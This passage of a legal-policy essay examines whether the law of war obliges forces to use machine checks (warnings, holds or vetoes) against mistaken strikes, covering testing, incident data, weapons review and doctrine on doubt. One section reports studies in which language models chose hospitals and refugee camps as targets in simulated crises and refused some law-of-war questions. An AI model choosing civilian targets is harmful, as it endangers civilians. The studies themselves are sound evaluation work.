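Each of these trials has to be a mistaken strike, because the aim is to measure how often the check misses mistakes. If 20 strikes in 1,000 are mistaken, a force would have to carry out about 15,000 real strikes to make 300 mistakes, and would then have to discover all of them, so testers will need staged or historical cases instead. Mines are easier to test, because a manufacturer can test 3,000 identical ones to show that fewer than one in a thousand stays live, as the 1996 protocol requires. Mistaken strikes differ from one another, so a test that used 300 photographs of the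 same ten clinics would be closer to ten trials than to 300.

Planners can have a duty to run the check even if it misses more than 1% of mistakes. The check in the example misses one in five and is still worth eleven hours. A miss rate below 1% is necessary only if planners want to use the check in place of other precautions. Showing that the check is worth running still takes a decent amount of data. If the 16 catches came from a single trial with 20 mistakes, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

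The results also hold only for conditions like those of the test. Palantir, the company behind Maven, already sells something close to a machine check, called the Collateral Concern Check Framework. The software searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing, using the global No Strike List and any other data sets the customer chooses. The customer also sets the search radius and the number of times the search runs. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that the No Strike List can be out of date. The product's miss rate therefore depends on its settings and data, so a trial with a wide radius and current data would reveal little about how the software performs with a narrow radius and an old list.

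Enemies also learn to fool a check, so good results become outdated, and a force has to keep testing its check if it wants to keep claiming that it works. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* argues that many risks of military AI are unavoidable, and that unforeseeable civilian harm can occur even after rigorous review and careful deployment.

### Two thousand incidents

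The best evidence about which mistakes a check should catch comes from CNA, a nonprofit research organisation that works for the US Navy. Its analysts have studied about 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians, in countries including Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. Lewis and Ilachinski used this work to ask where AI might help.

Lewis and Ilachinski report that in about half of the incidents in which American forces harmed civilians in Afghanistan, the forces had mistaken civilians for the enemy. The forces had assumed that civilians died because they were near real targets. Sometimes a person's appearance or behaviour misled them. In other cases they correctly identified a fighter's vehicle, lost track of it, and followed a civilian one without noticing. Where the target was real, the forces had usually not expected to harm civilians. Civilians had been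 inside a building unseen, or had walked into the area in the last moments, when drone operators often zoom in on the target and lose sight of its surroundings.

Lewis and Ilachinski propose four AI alerts for these problems:

- one that notices people moving into the area around a target;
- one that compares the latest images with those behind the original estimate of civilian harm, and points out changes such as extra vehicles beside a building;
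- one that detects when the vehicle under surveillance is no longer the one the operators began tracking;
- one that recognizes protective symbols, which are hard to make out through an infrared camera.

All four are warnings. Lewis and Ilachinski come closer to a hold when they discuss the Kabul drone strike of August 2021. They suggest that an alert about civilians entering the area might have worked together with "an automated pause", but they do not propose a veto.

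CNA's shorter paper, *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, sorts the incidents into 12 pathways to harm and concludes that AI could at least partly mitigate all of them. This conclusion is an expert judgement about what tools might do, not a measurement of their effects. The incidents also can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate, because all of them harmed civilians. Measuring how often an alert would interrupt lawful strikes would require testing it on lawful strikes as well. Lewis and Ilachinski mention that Australian forces had found software that recognizes protected symbols useful in field experiments, but they give no figures.

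The files on incidents of civilian harm would make a good test set. Testers could mix them with records of lawful strikes, remove anything investigators learned after each strike, and see which strikes the check would stop. This replay would put nobody in danger. Running the check silently during a real campaign would be more realistic, but testers could hardly justify staying silent if it flagged a strike on a clinic.

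CNA also measures results in the field with a harm rate, which is the number of strikes that harm civilians divided by the number of all strikes. In Afghanistan, commanders changed their tactics after CNA's analysis, and civilian harm fell by 20% within a year. Lewis and Ilachinski caution that the harm rate also depends on the terrain, the type of operation and whether the enemy deliberately endangers civilians. If a force installed a check just as the fighting moved out of a city, the rate would fall even if the check did nothing. A better test would give the check to randomly chosen headquarters first and compare them with those still waiting for it.

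Better targeting may not make military operations much less successful. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a finding that special operations missions succeeded more often as they harmed civilians less often. Better intelligence could have caused both improvements, so the finding doesn't show that a check would do the same. But it is evidence against assuming that reducing civilian harm always puts the attacker at a disadvantage.

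At the moment, the United States could hardly calculate a harm rate. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon report on the department's center for protecting civilians, which shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025. The Pentagon also abandoned a database for tracking civilian harm. In May 2026 the head of Central Command said he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions used against Iran, while the monitoring group Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents. A harm rate based on the official count would be close to zero before anyone installed a check, so no check could appear to reduce it.

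### What the language-model studies measured

Several recent studies test how well large language models, the technology behind chatbots, follow the laws of war. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per turn for each country from a menu of 30. Gemini chose at least one civilian target, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, in 16.7% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third, and LLaMA in 66.7%. The average expected civilian deaths per strike on civilian or dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

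Half the available actions were military strikes, which Drinkall concedes may have encouraged aggression, and no human players took part for comparison. More importantly for a machine check, the models chose their own targets rather than deciding whether to stop a strike that someone else had planned.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models' knowledge of the rules with 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American documents on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. In one question, a strike is likely to kill 15 civilians, and the right answer is that proportionality and feasible precautions together constrain it. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 scored highest, with 95.4%.

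GPT-4o tied for the top score on a test of the rules, yet it struck civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. The tasks are very different, but the contrast is a good reason not to treat an exam score as evidence that a model can check strikes. Some of the models also refused to answer questions containing words like "engage" or "hostile intent". Anyone testing a check would have to decide in advance whether a refusal counts as a hold or a miss.

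Newer models do better at applying the law. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models to plan operations in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a lawful recommendation in 92.0% of the situations where the law imposed a constraint, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.0%. Stronger models have appeared since these tests in early 2026, so the best ones would probably now score higher. Three military lawyers wrote the scoring checklists, but three of the nine tested models applied them.

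The small models, which can run on a laptop in the field, scored only 31% to 38.5%. When Li and colleagues compressed one of them to save memory, its score fell from 31% to 7.5%. If a force tested a large model at headquarters and then fielded a compressed version of a small one, it would not know how well the fielded check worked.

In their WARBENCH tests, Li and colleagues found that models that broke the law had usually failed to notice that a constraint applied, rather than noticing it and carrying on. A separate program that only looks for protected sites might therefore help. But WARBENCH did not test such a program, because its models planned attacks rather than reviewing them.

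*Poli-Bias* (2026) is closer to a checking task. It has models judge a described attack, then judge it again with the parties swapped. In one scenario, a 2,000-pound bomb aimed at a single suspected militant kills 106 civilians. The model condemned the attack whether Saudi Arabia or Yemen carried it out, but when Yemen was the attacker, it first questioned one of the scenario's factual premises. A machine check should be no more lenient towards its own side, and testers could use the same swap to measure this. However, the scenario includes the death toll and the experts' view that safer options existed, and neither would be available to a check before a strike.

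None of these studies tests a veto directly. A direct test would give the software plans that other people had made, a minority of them mistaken, together with the evidence available at the time. The testers would count the mistaken plans it allowed and the sound plans it blocked, and then see whether officers with the check approved fewer mistaken strikes than officers without it.

### Trials with military staff

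The US Air Force has come closest to the right design, though it was studying a different question. In 2025 it ran a series of experiments called DASH, in which software helped military staff plan operations. The second, that summer, compared human teams with teams of humans and machines at matching weapons to targets. The software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while the people took 16 minutes to produce three. Not all of the software's options were workable. An officer told The War Zone that it might, for example, pick a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. The Air Force said the software was about as accurate as people, and that in one case a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

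Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that in the third experiment, in September 2025, 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, against 48% of the humans' plans. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds caveats from the colonel in charge. The organisers had deliberately put the staff under stress and given them unfamiliar problems. The winning company had carefully prepared the data for its software, and none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

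"Viable" in these trials meant that a plan made tactical sense. The published results do not include civilian harm. The Air Force could measure such harm by hiding clinics and refugee convoys among the targets and counting how many each team approved.

According to The Intercept, an AI assistant that analyses data on the civilian population cut the time staff needed for their assessments by 97% during a recent Army exercise. This is relevant to feasibility because faster assessments make a precaution less burdensome. But the time saved doesn't show that the assessments were right, or that anyone changed a strike because of them.

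### From the average to the single attack

*Demonstrably* sparing civilians means sparing them on average over many strikes, but the duty applies to each strike. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the law as requiring feasible precautions before "each attack". A planner might therefore object that the check in the worked example catches a mistake in only 16 of 1,000 attacks, so it will almost certainly do nothing useful in the one being planned.

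But the planner doesn't know which 16. The law judges people on the information they had at the time, and a planner who knows nothing special about a strike has no better information than the average. Running the check gives the planner a 1.6% chance of catching a mistake and delays the strike by an average of 39 seconds. For a strike on a building, that delay is plainly worth it. If the check pauses the strike, the chance that the strike is a mistake rises to about one in four, and with those odds few reasonable officers would refuse to look again.

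The average is a poor guide when planners know something that sets a strike apart. If a drone crew has watched a tank fire its gun in empty desert, the chance of a mistake is far below one in 50, and skipping the check may be reasonable. A check might also look useful overall because it catches most mistakes in cities, even if it raises only false alarms in the mountains. The overall result would not create a duty to use it in the mountains, so testers should report results separately for different kinds of target and terrain.

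Whoever claims that there is a duty is usually expected to prove that the check works, and a prosecutor would certainly have to prove it in a criminal trial. But outsiders cannot run the comparison, because armed forces hold the strike records, the images and usually the software. If lack of proof were always a defence, a force could escape the duty by never testing its check.

Campaigners want governments to take more responsibility for showing that civilians are protected. Human Rights Watch asks states to set out in doctrine how they will maintain the standard of civilian protection if they use AI in the use of force, and to develop common practices for testing. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* points out that the Pentagon does not specifically require its targeting algorithms to recognize aid workers and other humanitarian actors, and treats this as a failure to take feasible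 precautions. It proposes pass/fail tests of whether the algorithms refrain from recommending strikes where protected emblems are present. Those tests would apply to software that proposes targets, but they would suit a machine check just as well if someone specified the number of trials and the conditions. How much weight a legal review should give the results is a separate question.

Who bears the burden of proof should depend on what the check can do. A warning has so little downside that modest evidence, such as a replay of old incidents, should be enough to require a force to use one it already has. A force should not be able to argue that the check is unproven if it has the records but refuses to run the replay, or if it has abandoned its database of civilian harm. For an absolute veto, whoever wants to install it should have to show that it reduces civilian harm, and that the machine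 alone does better than officers who review its pauses.

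## Whether a commander must obey the machine

A force that must run a check must also take account of the result, because running a program and ignoring what it finds does not verify a target. But taking account of a result is a much weaker duty than obeying it. Planners take account of an informant's report and may still conclude that the informant is wrong. If the check flags the warehouse an hour before the strike, the commander might have to read the alert, wait until someone has investigated it, or cancel the strike. Those duties correspond roughly to a warning, a hold and an absolute veto.

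### When something "becomes apparent"

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack arises once it "becomes apparent" that the attack would be unlawful, but the drafters did not specify to whom. They are very unlikely to have meant a machine, since Brazil's delegation took the phrase to mean becoming aware, and the treaty's duties fall on states and people. If software detects a red crescent but only stores the result in a log, nothing has become apparent to anyone. For the duty to arise, the result has to reach a person who can stop the strike or alert someone who can.

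An army cannot escape the duty by arranging for nobody to receive the results. Jensen quotes an example from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations. In it, attackers have mapped an enemy network and are waiting for authorisation while an operator monitors the network. Someone must tell the commander about any material change as soon as possible. The experts add that even people who neither planned nor decided on an attack must take appropriate steps if they learn information suggesting the target is protected. A technician who sees the alert about the warehouse is in much the same position.

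Whether the alert obliges the officer to stop the strike depends on what it shows. In the earlier worked example, about one in four of the strikes that the check paused was a mistake. Those odds are alarming, but they do not make it evident that this target is a clinic, so a warning light alone will usually only raise a doubt. If the screen also displays that morning's photograph, with the ambulances and the queue, the officer can see that the target is a clinic, which can trigger the duty to stop.

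Quéguiner would require a pause on weaker evidence. In his example, aircrew who see a protective emblem may not attack unless further information shows that the target is military, even though the emblem could be fake. They may not treat silence from headquarters as permission.

A machine is badly placed to make it apparent that harm would be *excessive*. Suppose planners decide to destroy every bridge over a river to stop an advancing army. As Quéguiner points out, each pilot might think that destroying one bridge does not justify the expected deaths, even though the whole operation is proportionate. Britain declared when it ratified the Protocol that military advantage means the advantage of the attack considered as a whole, according to the text in the ICRC's *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom* (1998). A machine that checks one bridge cannot assess that advantage,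 but it can report forty people under the bridge when the planners assumed there were none. Someone who knows the whole plan must then reassess the attack.

Under the clause, a machine's failure to object also does not authorize an attack. Quéguiner stresses that instructions issued before an attack can never be final. A tank driver who sees civilians sheltering under the bridge must at least suspend fire, even if the software found nobody there.

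### The presumptions in case of doubt

Most alerts will leave an officer unsure, so the rules on doubt matter more in practice than the clause on cancelling attacks. Article 50 of the Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they doubt whether that person is one. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for schools and other objects normally used for civilian purposes.

The presumption for objects is about how a building is being used, and it applies only if the building's normal purpose is civilian. A clinic clearly qualifies, but a warehouse might not. If the officer cannot tell whether the building is still a warehouse, the presumption may not help, and the argument has to rest on the duty to verify.

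Schmitt wrote in 2013 that lawyers generally regarded the rule for persons as customary but disagreed about the rule for objects. An earlier group of Tallinn experts avoided the dispute by allowing an attack on an object whose status was in doubt only "following a careful assessment", which Schmitt admitted was tautological. HPCR's more useful manual on air warfare repeats the presumption for persons, but allows an attack on an ordinarily civilian object if the commander has reasonable grounds to believe that it "has become and remains" a military objective. The word "remains" matters when records are old, because last year's photographs may show that a building became a weapons store but are poor evidence that it still is one.

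The United States has changed its position. Its 2015 manual denied that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status for persons or objects, according to an article in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series (2023). Another article in the same series quotes one of the Pentagon's reasons, that a presumption might encourage defenders to hide among civilians. The manual's 2023 revision requires commanders to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* calls this a "legal duty to presume". Even before the revision, the law professor Adil Haque had argued that the rule on doubt, whatever its past status, was now "widely accepted" as custom, according to a third article in the series.

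An argument about American strikes can therefore draw on a presumption that the United States now recognizes. Article 52 applies the presumption as long as there is doubt, while under the American wording it gives way once the information "indicates" a military objective. At the warehouse, the old photographs indicate a weapons store and the machine's alert indicates a clinic, and the American wording alone does not settle which should prevail.

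An attacker in real doubt must look again whether or not their state accepts the presumption, so this dispute about objects matters mainly when the second look doesn't resolve the doubt. If the officer still cannot tell whether soldiers are using a school, a state bound by Article 52 must not attack it. A state that rejects the presumption could instead ask whether a reasonable commander would attack on that evidence.

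Under Britain's declaration, the presumption for persons applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after commanders have assessed the information reasonably available to them from all sources. The presumption also does not override a commander's duty to protect troops or "preserve his military situation", in conformity with the rest of the Protocol. If a check suggests that a man on a road is a farmer, a British commander may weigh the alert against the other information before deciding whether the presumption applies, but the duty to verify continues in the meantime. Britain attached no such limit to the presumption for objects, so for its commanders an alert about a school should carry more weight than an alert about a person.

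### How much doubt is too much

Schmitt argues that doubt rules out an attack only if it would make a reasonable attacker hesitate in the same circumstances. That attacker may consider the safety of friendly forces, the value of the target and the chance of another opportunity. In his view, more doubt is tolerable on a "hot" battlefield than in a quiet area. Quéguiner is stricter. He says commanders must be convinced that the target is military, and he considers bombing on mere suspicion a violation of the principle of distinction.

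Software needs a more exact threshold. Schmitt wants the human operators of autonomous weapons to set the level of doubt at which the weapon will not attack, and to adjust it to the circumstances. If they set it unreasonably high, so that the weapon attacks despite serious doubt, they violate the ban on indiscriminate attacks. He concedes that it will be hard to turn human reasonableness into an algorithm.

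People must also choose the score at which a machine check flags a strike. A commander who obeys the check is therefore following a decision by other people, who may have made it months earlier without knowing anything about the target. Armies do something similar when they issue rules of engagement. The people who set the threshold had more time to think, but the commander knows more about the strike.

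A simple calculation shows why an alert that justifies a hold may not justify a veto. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged strike is mistaken, *H* the harm a mistaken strike would do, and *L* the loss from giving up a lawful one. Blocking flagged strikes does more good than harm only if

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*L*.

If *p* is one in four, a veto is worthwhile only when the harm from a mistaken strike, *H*, is more than three times the loss from giving up a lawful one. A hold only delays the strike, as long as the target stays put and the reviewer does not wrongly cancel lawful strikes. If the reviewer catches a fraction *r* of the mistakes, the hold is worthwhile when *rpH* > *D*, where *D* is the loss from the delay. For a building that will still be there tomorrow, *D* is close to zero, so even a small chance of a mistake is enough to justify a hold. The law does not put lives and military gains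 on a single scale, but a reasonable attacker has to compare them somehow.

### From a warning to a hold

The rules on doubt support the following argument for a hold:

1. Attackers may not strike while they have enough doubt about a target to make a reasonable attacker hesitate.
2. An alert from a check with a good record gives a reasonable attacker that much doubt, unless other evidence already answers it.
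3. Attackers in doubt must do everything feasible to resolve it.
4. Therefore, after such an alert, they must not strike until someone has looked again and resolved the doubt.

The argument from the rules on doubt requires a pause, and a hold enforces one. But an officer who reads a warning and stops the strike has also paused, so those rules alone do not require software to stop it. Requiring the software also depends on the earlier argument about feasible precautions, that busy officers miss messages and a short delay does little harm. Both arguments are fairly strong for a planned strike on a building, so the law supports a hold more readily than a veto.

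Leaving a warning unread does not excuse the commander. The warning may not have made anything "apparent", but HPCR's test for doubtful objects refers to information reasonably available to the commander, and a message on the commander's own system is surely available. Failing to read it would also be hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target.

When an officer takes a second look at a strike the machine has held, evidence must be able to change the officer's mind. Otherwise, the hold only delays the strike. Jensen quotes Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, who argue that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, is not exercising human control in any substantive sense. The same is true of an officer who presses "release" out of habit.

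Frequent false alarms weaken premise 2 but don't necessarily defeat it. Even if only one alert in thirty is right, that chance of bombing a clinic is a good reason to spend ten minutes looking at the building. An alert is worthless as evidence, however, if the check flags lawful strikes at the same rate as mistaken ones. Officers may also learn that a check makes a particular error, such as mistaking red awnings for red crescents. They can then dismiss an alert quickly once they have seen the awning, because seeing it resolves the doubt.

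When a target will be gone before anyone could finish a review, a commander may sensibly set the machine check to warn instead of holding the attack. Suppose the check then warns that a supposed missile launcher is really a mobile crane. The lack of time does not make the vehicle any more likely to be a launcher, and the word "feasible" limits the duty to verify the target, not the ban on attacking civilian objects.

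If a drone crew has just watched the vehicle raise a missile, the alert adds little doubt and the commander may fire. If the only evidence is a blurred shape, Quéguiner's test would require the commander to hold fire. Schmitt's test would allow more risk for a valuable target that may not reappear, but the attacker must still act reasonably. Quéguiner applied his stricter view to strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003, when American forces reportedly attacked buildings without knowing for certain who was inside. They relied partly on tracing satellite phones, which a leader could have handed to someone else.

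A hold is hardest to justify when troops are under fire in close combat, and the rules on doubt allow for that. Schmitt's reasonable attacker may consider the soldiers' safety, and Britain's declaration expressly protects the commander's duty towards them. The soldiers may also have information that the machine lacks. If they can see gunfire coming from a school, its current use is no longer in doubt, even if an alert correctly identifies the building as a school. The alert still matters because children may be inside, and the commander must consider whether the expected harm would be excessive.

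The danger has to be real, however. The British military lawyer A. P. V. Rogers considered aircrew who judge it too dangerous to get close enough to identify a target. He concluded that they should not attack if there is a real risk of harming civilians by mistake and neither they nor friendly forces are in immediate danger. The exception is meant for soldiers under fire, so an officer cannot rely on it merely to finish the day's target list.

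### A veto nobody on the spot can lift

A hold works only if the person who reviews the strike is thinking clearly. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack them. Schmitt notes that the ship's computers correctly showed the plane climbing. Official investigators suggested that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role, as the crew fitted the evidence to the attack they expected. Another warning might not have helped, since the correct reading was already available. If the software had paused the launch, the crew, under the same stress, would probably have overridden the pause.

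In 1994 two American fighter pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. They had made a close visual pass and taken a second look but still mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones, and controllers in a surveillance aircraft also made errors. Schmitt cites both cases against the belief that a human in the loop prevents such mistakes. The cases also support a veto that the people making the attack cannot lift, because haste and pressure can distort their review as badly as their original decision.

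Armed forces already take some decisions away from people on the spot. HPCR's manual recommends that an "appropriate level of command" decide on any attack on a civilian airliner that has lost its protection. Britain promised on ratification that it would directly attack dams, dykes and nuclear power stations only with high-level authorisation. A veto that only a distant headquarters could lift would follow the same pattern, though someone would have to decide which headquarters. Such a veto is much easier to defend than an absolute one because a person would still make the final decision.

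The *Vincennes* case also shows the danger of a veto. Had the aircraft been attacking, a machine that mistook it for an airliner and vetoed the shot might have let it sink the ship. HPCR's manual lists altitude, speed and flight profile among the facts that may help to identify an aircraft, but it also calls for attackers to consider how immediate the threat is. A crew with minutes to act may not have time to reach a distant headquarters, and an absolute veto would leave them no recourse.

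An absolute veto also stops people from acting on better information. Suppose the aid organisation calls to confirm that its clinic moved out of the warehouse yesterday and that soldiers have moved in. An officer reviewing a hold can use that information, but an absolute veto stays in place until the software changes its finding. Jensen quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian's observation that the law's vague terms leave room for context and human judgement, while an algorithm needs precise labels that may not exist.

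The ICRC's view that the law requires people to make these judgements also counts against a duty to obey the machine, but an absolute veto does not clearly break the law. Jensen argues that Article 57 requires no human judgement at all, and nothing in the article obliges a commander to attack. A state could therefore adopt an absolute veto as policy. Jensen's argument shows at most that the law permits a machine to make the final decision, not that the law requires it.

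Blocking a strike can also lead to civilian deaths. A launcher that is spared may later fire on a city, and a commander whom the machine wrongly stops from attacking transmission lines outside a town may attack the telephone exchange in the centre instead. The commander could still refrain from attacking the exchange, but a veto that rules out the safer attack is not clearly a precaution that protects civilians.

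The case for an absolute veto is strongest when no person can recheck the target. Under Jensen's rule, autonomous weapons must be able to abort on evidence from their own sensors, because there may be nobody nearby to confirm what they have detected. He does not extend the rule to a missile that people have aimed at a building they chose, but the same practical problem arises if the missile's seeker detects a red crescent in the last seconds and has no link to its crew. Its designers must therefore decide in advance whether it will fly on or turn away.

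Other weapons can wait for a human decision. Jensen mentions the Israeli Harpy NG, a drone that circles over an area looking for enemy radars and can stay in the air for up to nine hours. With a working data link, a weapon like that could send its crew a picture and circle until they replied, so there would be little reason to give its software the final decision.

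## What weapons review can and cannot settle

Long before any commander picks a target, designers decide whether a missile will turn away from a red crescent. The main legal control at that stage is weapons review, in which a state's own lawyers examine a new weapon before its forces use it. Reviewers can find out whether a veto works and attach conditions to a weapon that has one. They have much less power to require a veto.

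### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether the Protocol, or any other international law that binds it, would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers consider the normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, stresses that they must also consider human rights and environmental law. A check that counts mobile phones could therefore raise a privacy question, even though it is meant to protect the phones' owners.

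The treaty does not specify who conducts the review. Some states have standing committees, but a single official in the defence ministry could do it. Buchan accepts that even a battlefield commander could, with a legal adviser, though he doubts that either would know enough to review complex AI. A state that buys a weapon must review it itself and cannot rely on the opinion of the seller or another government, so a manufacturer's promise that its missile recognizes hospitals is not enough.

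Fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct such reviews, according to a 2019 count that Buchan cites, although 174 states have joined the Protocol. States usually keep their reviews secret, so the true number may be higher, and it is hard to tell how rigorous the reviews are.

Among states outside the Protocol, only the United States and Israel are known to review weapons. Israel praises the practice without accepting a legal duty. The United States treats it as policy and has said that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law." Schmitt argued in 2013 that customary law obliges every state to review new weapons before using them, though not during development, and that lawyers disagree about whether the duty extends to new methods of warfare. The American denial weakens that argument. Buchan finds a better basis in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states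 to "respect and ensure respect" for the conventions. He reasons that a state cannot do this unless it checks whether its forces can use a weapon lawfully before fielding it. The United States, Israel and Iran are all parties to those conventions.

### Whether a check needs a review

A check built into a missile almost certainly needs a weapons review. The Netherlands and Switzerland told the UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2017 that a missile's review must cover any targeting sensor installed as part of it. If the missile has already passed a review, adding the check requires another, because the missile's function changes when it can abandon its target. Galliott and Scholz cite the official commentary on Article 36, which extends the duty of review to existing weapons that a state modifies in a way that alters their function.

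This review would need to be substantive, because a veto in flight can move an explosion instead of preventing it. A missile that turns away from a clinic still has to come down somewhere, and in a crowded district it may not be able to reach empty ground. Its preset failsafe could send it into the apartment block next door. A device that can only stop strikes adds no new targets if it acts before launch, but if it acts in flight, reviewers need to know where the diverted missile would come down.

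Lawyers disagree about whether software that runs at headquarters, separately from the weapon, counts as a means of warfare. Buchan defines a means of warfare as equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. He therefore includes software that helps people find targets, such as Israel's Lavender, even though people make the final decisions. Software that only maps terrain or helps a pilot navigate falls outside his definition. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) likewise treats target-recognition software as a means of warfare whether it runs in a missile, a drone or a data centre.

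Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, take a narrower view. They count as means only weapons and the equipment a weapon needs to operate as intended, and they define a method as the way a force uses those means. In their view, software that gives a commander recommendations is neither a means nor a method, and the same is true of a computer used to prepare slides for a targeting meeting. However, they think software could reasonably count as a method if it nominates targets that other systems then strike without anyone making a further decision.

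Sari and Evans interpret "means and methods of attack" in Article 57, so their conclusion does not automatically apply to weapons review. It is a bigger problem for one of the arguments for a duty to use a check. If they are right, the duty to choose safer means and methods does not cover software at headquarters, and the case for requiring such software has to rest on the duty to verify.

A machine check is also harder to classify than Lavender, because it removes targets instead of adding them. It processes information used in targeting, which is enough for some of the writers Buchan follows. But a program that can only stop attacks hardly seems to have a direct impact on offensive capability, unless the force relies on it to attack more often. Under Sari and Evans's test, a warning is plainly outside the category. An absolute veto makes a decision automatically, but a decision not to attack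 does not determine how any attack is carried out.

American weapons review probably leaves out most checks run at headquarters. According to Buchan, the United States reviews weapons and weapon systems but not means and methods more generally. A 1979 Army regulation defined a weapon system more narrowly, limiting it to components with a direct injuring or damaging effect. American lawyers might therefore examine a veto built into a missile but never see the program that checks the same target against a no-strike list.

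Afina (2024), in *Combat Code Compliance*, accepts that some targeting software may fall outside Article 36 but argues that the duty to take precautions calls for a legal review anyway. Commanders who use a program assume it is reliable, and most cannot test it themselves, so someone else must test it first. This argument is a better basis for reviewing a headquarters check than a dispute over the word "means", and it also applies to states outside the Protocol. But it mainly shows that someone must test the program, and an engineer could do much of that without a lawyer.

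### What reviewers look for

A weapons review cannot by itself make a veto compulsory. Suppose an air force is considering two missiles that are identical except that one has a veto. If crews can aim the plain missile accurately at a barracks, its use is lawful in at least some circumstances, and the reviewers have no ground for rejecting it. Article 36 does not require them to compare it with the safer missile. Buchan describes the review as a legal assessment, separate from any ethical, policy or cost-benefit review. The comparison comes later, when a commander has both missiles available and Article 57 requires all feasible precautions in choosing between them.

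Schmitt would keep precautions out of the review altogether. He lists the review questions in a 2011 US Air Force instruction. Reviewers first ask whether a specific rule bans or restricts the weapon. If none does, they ask whether it is calculated to cause superfluous injury, and whether crews can direct it at a specific military objective or it would strike soldiers and civilians without distinction. None of these questions concerns precautions. In Schmitt's view, nobody can judge in advance what will be feasible, because that depends on the circumstances of each attack. He says the same of proportionality, except for weapons whose civilian harm is inevitable and predictable, such as malware written for one attack.

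That argument is convincing for a rifle or an ordinary bomb, which takes no precautions itself, but less so for a missile that scans for a red crescent in its last seconds of flight. No person is verifying the target at that moment, and the missile's ability to do so depends on work its designers finished long before. Testers can measure that ability, much as Jensen proposes that they test whether an autonomous weapon can call off an attack. Copeland (2024), who is responsible for Australia's weapons reviews, proposes a "functional" approach to autonomous weapons, in which reviewers consider both weapons law and the targeting rules relevant to a weapon's autonomous functions.

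The two positions can be reconciled. Reviewers can find that a missile recognizes nine in ten marked hospitals by day and only four in ten by night, but not whether a commander who relied on it one night, with a drone overhead and an hour to spare, did everything feasible. Schmitt is right about the second question, but reviewers should still answer the first before the attack.

Reviewers can test a veto, but they have no set standard for passing it. Sari and Evans point out that there is no agreement on whether a high level of certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. The lack of a standard matters most when a weapon depends on its software to tell soldiers from civilians, and less when a veto is an extra safeguard on a strike that people have properly verified.

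### Refusals and conditions

Reviewers could hardly refuse an ordinary missile just because it lacks a veto, but they might refuse a weapon that finds its own targets. Suppose a drone circles over an area and attacks military trucks, but often mistakes ambulances for them. Using it in a town would probably be indiscriminate. The reviewers might approve it for a stretch of desert with no civilian traffic, but refuse to approve it for towns until the manufacturer adds software that recognizes ambulances and breaks off the attack. Even then, they would be demanding a result, which the manufacturer could also achieve by having a person confirm each target.

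It is normal for a review to approve a weapon for some circumstances but not others. Buchan gives the example of a driverless vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed on firm ground in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. He thinks reviewers should give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which they may use it. The ICRC's guide to weapons reviews recommends writing such conditions into the rules of engagement or the weapon's operating procedures. Australia's guide has standard wording for a weapon that is "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations".

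Reviewers can also set conditions on a weapon's design. In a 2019 textbook that Buchan quotes, Sassòli writes that they may allow some weapons only with "construction changes that make certain uses impossible." Afina wants lawyers to work with developers on fail-safes for when a system's confidence that it has correctly identified a target drops below a set percentage. This is about as close as weapons review comes to requiring a machine veto.

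Reviewers can most easily justify requiring that the veto stay on when their approval depended on it. Suppose the circling drone attacks the wrong vehicle in 8% of trials without its veto and in 1% with it, and the reviewers approve it because of the 1% figure. A crew that switches off the veto is then using a weapon that nobody has approved. The plain missile would have passed without a veto, so its reviewers have little legal ground to insist that crews keep one on. The defence ministry can still require this as policy.

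Such a condition should say who may lift it and when. Otherwise a fake emblem would keep protecting a gun position after planners had realized the emblem was fake. The weapon's users also have to know about the condition. At a 2023 expert meeting on reviewing autonomous weapons, which Buchan cites, several participants said that users and their legal advisers needed to understand the circumstances for which reviewers had approved a weapon.

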